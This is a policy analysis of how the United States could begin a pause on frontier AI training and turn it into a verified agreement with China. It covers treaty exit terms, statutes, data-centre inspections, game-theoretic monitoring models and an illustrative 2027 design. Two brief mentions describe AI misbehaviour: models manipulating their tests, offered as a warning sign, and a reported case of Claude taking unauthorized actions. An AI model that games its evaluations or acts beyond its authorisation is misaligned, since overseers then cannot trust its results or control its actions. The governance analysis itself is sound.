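Wagman suggests a more specific conditional offer. The two governments would agree in advance on warning signs, such as rapid growth in the amount of AI research that AI does by itself, or more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests. Both would slow down when the signs appeared. A government that thinks the danger is remote could accept this easily because it expects to give up nothing. But most of the evidence would be inside the rival's labs, and each side could deny that a sign had appeared.

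### How to decide that a pause is over

A fixed end date for a pause is easy to check but has little to do with whether AI has become safer to build. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for better ways to end a pause in treaties on nuclear weapons, warships, biological weapons and the environment. None of these treaties names a condition that would end the whole treaty. They mostly explain how a dissatisfied state can leave.

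Finke grades possible ways to end a limit by how accurately they track the danger, how easily states can verify them, how much sovereignty they preserve and whether they have worked before. A fixed date is easy to verify and has precedent, but it tracks the danger poorly, partly because developers who expect a limit to expire can spend the time preparing to expand. Progress in safety, perhaps judged by a council of experts, is the most accurate test but has little precedent. An absence of AI accidents is easier to verify, but anyone who wanted to prolong the limit could cause an accident, and a year without accidents under restrictions is weak evidence of what would happen without them.

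Finke proposes that a treaty between NATO members and China postpone the hardest question, which is the conditions for relaxing its limit. The limit would last five years while a new organisation worked those out. If governments couldn't agree on them, they could extend the limit for two years or end it. A country could also leave at four months' notice after an extraordinary event, such as an outsider acquiring enough chips to compete. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about four months.

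The United States couldn't wait five years alone, but it could use the same two stages in a shorter pause. An end date would protect it if China didn't respond, and experts would use the time to write safety conditions for a joint pause. Anthropic has tried something similar on a small scale. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its previous work.

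### Statute or executive order?

A president can issue or revoke an executive order in a day. Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's main order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025. Passing or repealing a statute takes a majority in both houses of Congress and usually the president's signature. Marsh argues in *Early US policy priorities for AGI* that Congress offers more continuity than the executive, whose priorities can change completely every four years.

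Even a treaty might not last much longer than a statute. Finke points out that the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and has twice used the withdrawal clause of the Paris climate agreement.

A statute would also remove the companies' antitrust risk. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) concludes that labs would not break antitrust law by complying with a pause required by statute.

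But if China cheated, the United States would have to restart within weeks, and Congress might take months to repeal a law. Congress should therefore include in the statute the conditions for the president to lift the pause, such as published evidence of a forbidden Chinese training run. It attached a similar condition to its limits on anti-satellite tests in the 1980s. If the president could declare a violation without evidence, the statute would be hardly more durable than an executive order.

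Company promises are weaker still. In February 2026, as Firstpost reported, Anthropic removed its safety policy's requirement to pause or delay training if its models became too capable for its safeguards, citing "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

### Do small voluntary steps tell anyone anything?

Nine months later Anthropic announced new restraints. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026), the company waits 14 days before using a new model to help build the next, much less than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei himself recommends. Its researchers can still use the previous model during the wait, so Anthropic gives up only two weeks of the extra help the new one would have provided.

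Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical staff are moving to safety and security work, including some of the most senior people who had been making models more capable. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

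Six weeks is a serious delay for a company in that position. But Beijing compares China with the United States as a whole, and the other American labs kept training. If a competitor releases the next leading model in the meantime, American progress at the frontier may not slow at all. China therefore learns something about Anthropic from these steps but almost nothing about the United States.

The steps may have more effect at home. Amodei presents them as a demonstration and believes competitors copy responsible practices once job applicants and customers start to prefer the company that has them. The steps could also show lawmakers whether outsiders can check that a developer keeps to a waiting period. If Congress then required every American lab to wait 90 days, Beijing would have much more reason to take notice.

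### Opening American data centres first

China can reciprocate a pause only if it can see that the pause is happening. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows why secrecy makes mutual restraint harder. In its game, two companies choose how fast to advance, and both risk disaster if the stronger one's AI gets too far ahead of safety research. If each can hide its progress for a time, a company that abandons restraint can build a larger lead before the other reacts, so it has more reason to do so. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

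By inviting inspectors before China does, the United States would give up places to hide a secret programme. A government that planned to cheat would find this more costly than one that didn't. The methods vary in how much they reveal and how soon they could work:

- The government could publish the locations of its large AI data centres and the number of chips in each. Satellite images already reveal many of the sites.
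- Owners could attach devices that record what the chips do. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that informal checks of this kind at particular data centres could later grow into a formal agreement.
- A lab could repeat a small part of a training run in a data centre that both countries trust, to show that its account of the run was true without revealing the model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates this as moderately feasible and estimates that it would take one to six years to develop.
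- Owners could switch off or disconnect the chips and let the rival's inspectors confirm it. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, regards this as a last resort, because the chips could no longer serve customers.

None of these methods can prove that a country has no secret data centre elsewhere. Inspectors might also steal secrets, so American labs would want to limit them to counting chips and examining records, with no access to the models. One country can't keep up this openness alone for long. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that a state that acts cautiously alone may face the same dangers from other countries' systems and also have a weaker AI industry.

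### Idle chips and valuable secrets

To make sure companies use their chips only to serve customers, Marsh proposes public funding for equipment that would restrict a data centre to running models from an approved list. Companies could then keep their main source of revenue, so they would have less reason to fight the pause. The equipment still needs research, and fitting it would take a few thousand trained installers and auditors.

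Such equipment would also block safety research that involves training models. One compromise would be to confine that research to a few data centres under constant inspection and require labs to publish the results. In Fudenberg and Koh's game, faster progress in safety also makes mutual restraint easier to sustain.

If American computing power doubled every six months during a pause in training, Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that the United States was preparing to race ahead when the pause ended. A limit on new chips for AI labs would reassure them, but it would also encourage investors to build abroad.

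Better security gives the leader more time. Gan finds that, if the first country to finish ends the danger, halving the rate at which American progress reaches China and using the extra time for a longer pause would cut the risk of a global catastrophe from 29% to 18%. Labs would therefore have to share safety research while guarding model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the methods that make models more capable. Some discoveries both improve safety and make models more capable, so officials would face difficult decisions about what to publish.

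The United States also couldn't reassure China by promising to delete a dangerous model. Barnett explains that ordinary training leaves many copies on many chips, and that the weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive. Nobody knows how to prove that every copy has been deleted. A pause would therefore have to begin before the training run that worries people.

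### Which allies, and on what terms?

If allied countries adopted the same limit on the same day, American labs would have fewer places to move their training. But an alliance can also look threatening. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) favours a joint AI project led by the United States and its allies. It acknowledges that rivals could feel threatened by advanced AI, but would exclude China because of the risk of espionage. A shared limit would alarm Beijing less than a shared project, since it would only restrict what the allies do.

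If China stopped its own labs, it would want other countries to join. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months. Without worldwide enforcement, an agreement between the United States and China might gain a couple of years before the next closest developer caught up. Scher and colleagues expect that the two countries could together persuade nearly every other country to take part.

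### From a first move to an agreement

A joint pause can last longer than an American one because neither country gains on the other. In Gan's model, a 24-month joint pause reduces the risk of a catastrophe to 7%, again assuming that the first country to finish ends the danger. Gan uses a game to examine whether two rivals would keep such an agreement.

In the game, each country is tempted to advance secretly because it gets 3.2 if it advances while the other waits, compared with 2.5 if both pause. The country that waits gets 0.6, and each gets 1.0 if both race. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries advance.

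Monitoring makes cheating less attractive because a government caught in time ends up in a race worth only 1.0. With a 32% chance of being caught, cheating is worth 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, which is no better than complying. Inspectors can therefore deter a secret programme without being nearly certain of finding it. But a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

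Inspectors must also discover a secret programme while there is still time to respond. If China began one at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up, and a detection rate of 3.2% a month would be enough. Because computing power keeps growing, a programme that began a year into the pause would catch up in 8.6 months, so inspectors would have to detect it faster. Faster detection costs more, and neither country will pay more for monitoring than it gains by avoiding a race. At Gan's prices, the most they will pay for is a rate of 5.6% a month.

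| Months into the joint pause | Time China would need to catch up in secret | Detection rate needed per month | Value of the agreement after paying for monitoring | Value of racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 3.2% | 1.64 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 3.7% | 1.49 | 1.0 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 4.4% | 1.30 | 1.0 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 5.4% | 1.04 | 1.0 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 6.7% | 0.70 | 1.0 |

The agreement stops being worthwhile at month 18.9, when the time to respond falls below 6.9 months. Cooperation holds through month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much, but the countries never reach an agreement if monitoring costs twice as much.

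Finally, the country that discovers cheating must be willing and able to restart quickly. In the example it is willing, because racing is worth 1.0 and waiting only 0.6. But cooperation lasts only until month 14.8 if restarting takes one month, and until month 10.9 if it takes two. A statute meant to protect the agreement could therefore shorten it by forcing the president to wait for Congress before restarting.

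Safety research can lengthen the agreement. If both countries promise to do equal amounts of it and can verify this, cooperation becomes more valuable and lasts until month 25.5.

Gan chose the payoffs, the risks behind them and the cost of monitoring. Gan also assumed that the United States could cheat for 12 months before China lost its chance to respond, that China starts 12 months from catching up, that computing power doubles every six months, that the planned pause lasts 36 months and that inspectors never raise a false alarm. Month 18.9 therefore illustrates how the terms interact and is not a forecast.

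Cooperation would end much sooner if China's own research were faster. At 27% of the American speed instead of 13%, it would end at month 8.0, and at 42% it would end at month 2.5. The gap in computing power suggests a speed between 27% and 42%, so cheap monitoring probably matters much more than it does in Gan's main example.

Extreme danger can also weaken the threat to restart. Gan's payoffs use a 40% risk of catastrophe from a race. With the 80% risk from his main scenario, the United States would at first rather keep waiting than join a race, so China could cheat without fear of a response. Six months of safety research would make a race less deadly and the threat believable, but cooperation would then last only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

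Fudenberg and Koh are more hopeful that danger can lead to restraint. In their game, constant racing no longer makes sense for either company when the risk is high enough. In the restrained outcome they describe, the company that is behind keeps racing until it draws level, and then both hold back. If governments behaved the same way, China might train at full speed throughout an American pause and still be willing to stop later.

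### What to prepare beforehand

Barnett lists preparations that would make later restraint possible without limiting AI now:

- Governments could track existing chips and require new ones to report their location.
- They could help to keep chip production in a few factories, where inspectors can count the output.
- They could pay for research on monitoring equipment that can withstand attacks by a hostile state.
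- They could require developers to report their models' capabilities, and could begin exchanging information with rivals.

Some of this could start at once. Marsh thinks American intelligence agencies could locate much of the world's AI computing power without foreign help, because large data centres are hot and hard to hide. At home, the government could probably already demand information from owners under the Defense Production Act. Marsh suggests limiting a first deal with China to openness about AI progress and mutual checks on large data centres.

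Barnett warns that governments may not notice when they have waited too long. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would make an agreement unenforceable. A compute limit could also lose its effect quickly, because better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given capability every year, with estimates ranging from threefold to sixtyfold. The limit would probably last only a few months unless research were restricted too.

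### A worked design for 2027

The following design is an illustration, and its dates are invented. It assumes a Congress and a president who both want a pause.

From January to June 2027, American officials explain the plan to Beijing in private, while the government compiles its register of chips and practises inspections at two American sites. Congress also passes a law that takes effect on 1 July and expires on 31 October unless the president certifies that China has matched it.

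On 1 July, American companies stop every training run above 10²⁴ operations, anywhere in the world. This limit, from Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, is low enough to affect China too, since training DeepSeek's R1 model took about four times as many operations. Companies use most chips to serve customers and move safety training to a few inspected data centres.

**1 August.** The United States admits Chinese and third-country inspectors to its two largest training sites.

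China has until 15 October to respond. To match the pause, it must order its labs to observe the same limit, hand over a list of its large AI data centres and admit inspectors to two that the United States chooses. A lack of new Chinese models doesn't count, because a chip shortage could have the same effect. Because China would be pausing while behind, the United States promises in return to publish its safety research and not to tighten export controls while China complies.

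The first term lasts four months because the American lead may be short. If the raw lead is six months, the United States would still be two months ahead at the end of the term, even if China had borrowed nothing from American labs. If the raw lead is only four months and China had borrowed nothing, China would catch up on the last day. Rivals took longer than four months to answer some of the Cold War initiatives, so the private talks have to come first.

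If China matches the pause, the law renews it until 30 April 2028, and both countries begin regular inspections. Either country can restart within a week if it publishes evidence of a forbidden training run. A joint group of experts starts writing the conditions for raising the limit, as Finke recommends. China would have used the first four months to catch up, so in the 12-month case it would need eight more months to draw level in secret, only slightly more than the 6.9 months that Gan's example requires. If China needed eight or nine months in total, four or five would be left, and the agreement would work only if monitoring cost about half as much as in Gan's example. The two governments would therefore have to make inspections faster or limit new chips before they renewed the pause again.

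The pause ends on 31 October if China doesn't match it. In the 12-month case, the United States still has about half of its original lead in capability and two-thirds of its catch-up time. It also has four months of extra safety research, inspectors with some experience and a register of chips. American labs could return to full speed, or the government could require them to keep more of their computing power for safety. The United States could also leave open an offer to pause again within 30 days if China accepted the same limit and inspections.

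China might do only part of what the law required, perhaps by handing over a list of data centres while its labs kept training. In that case, the law could allow the pause to be extended once, by one month. Without that limit, Beijing could keep American labs idle by making a small concession before each deadline.
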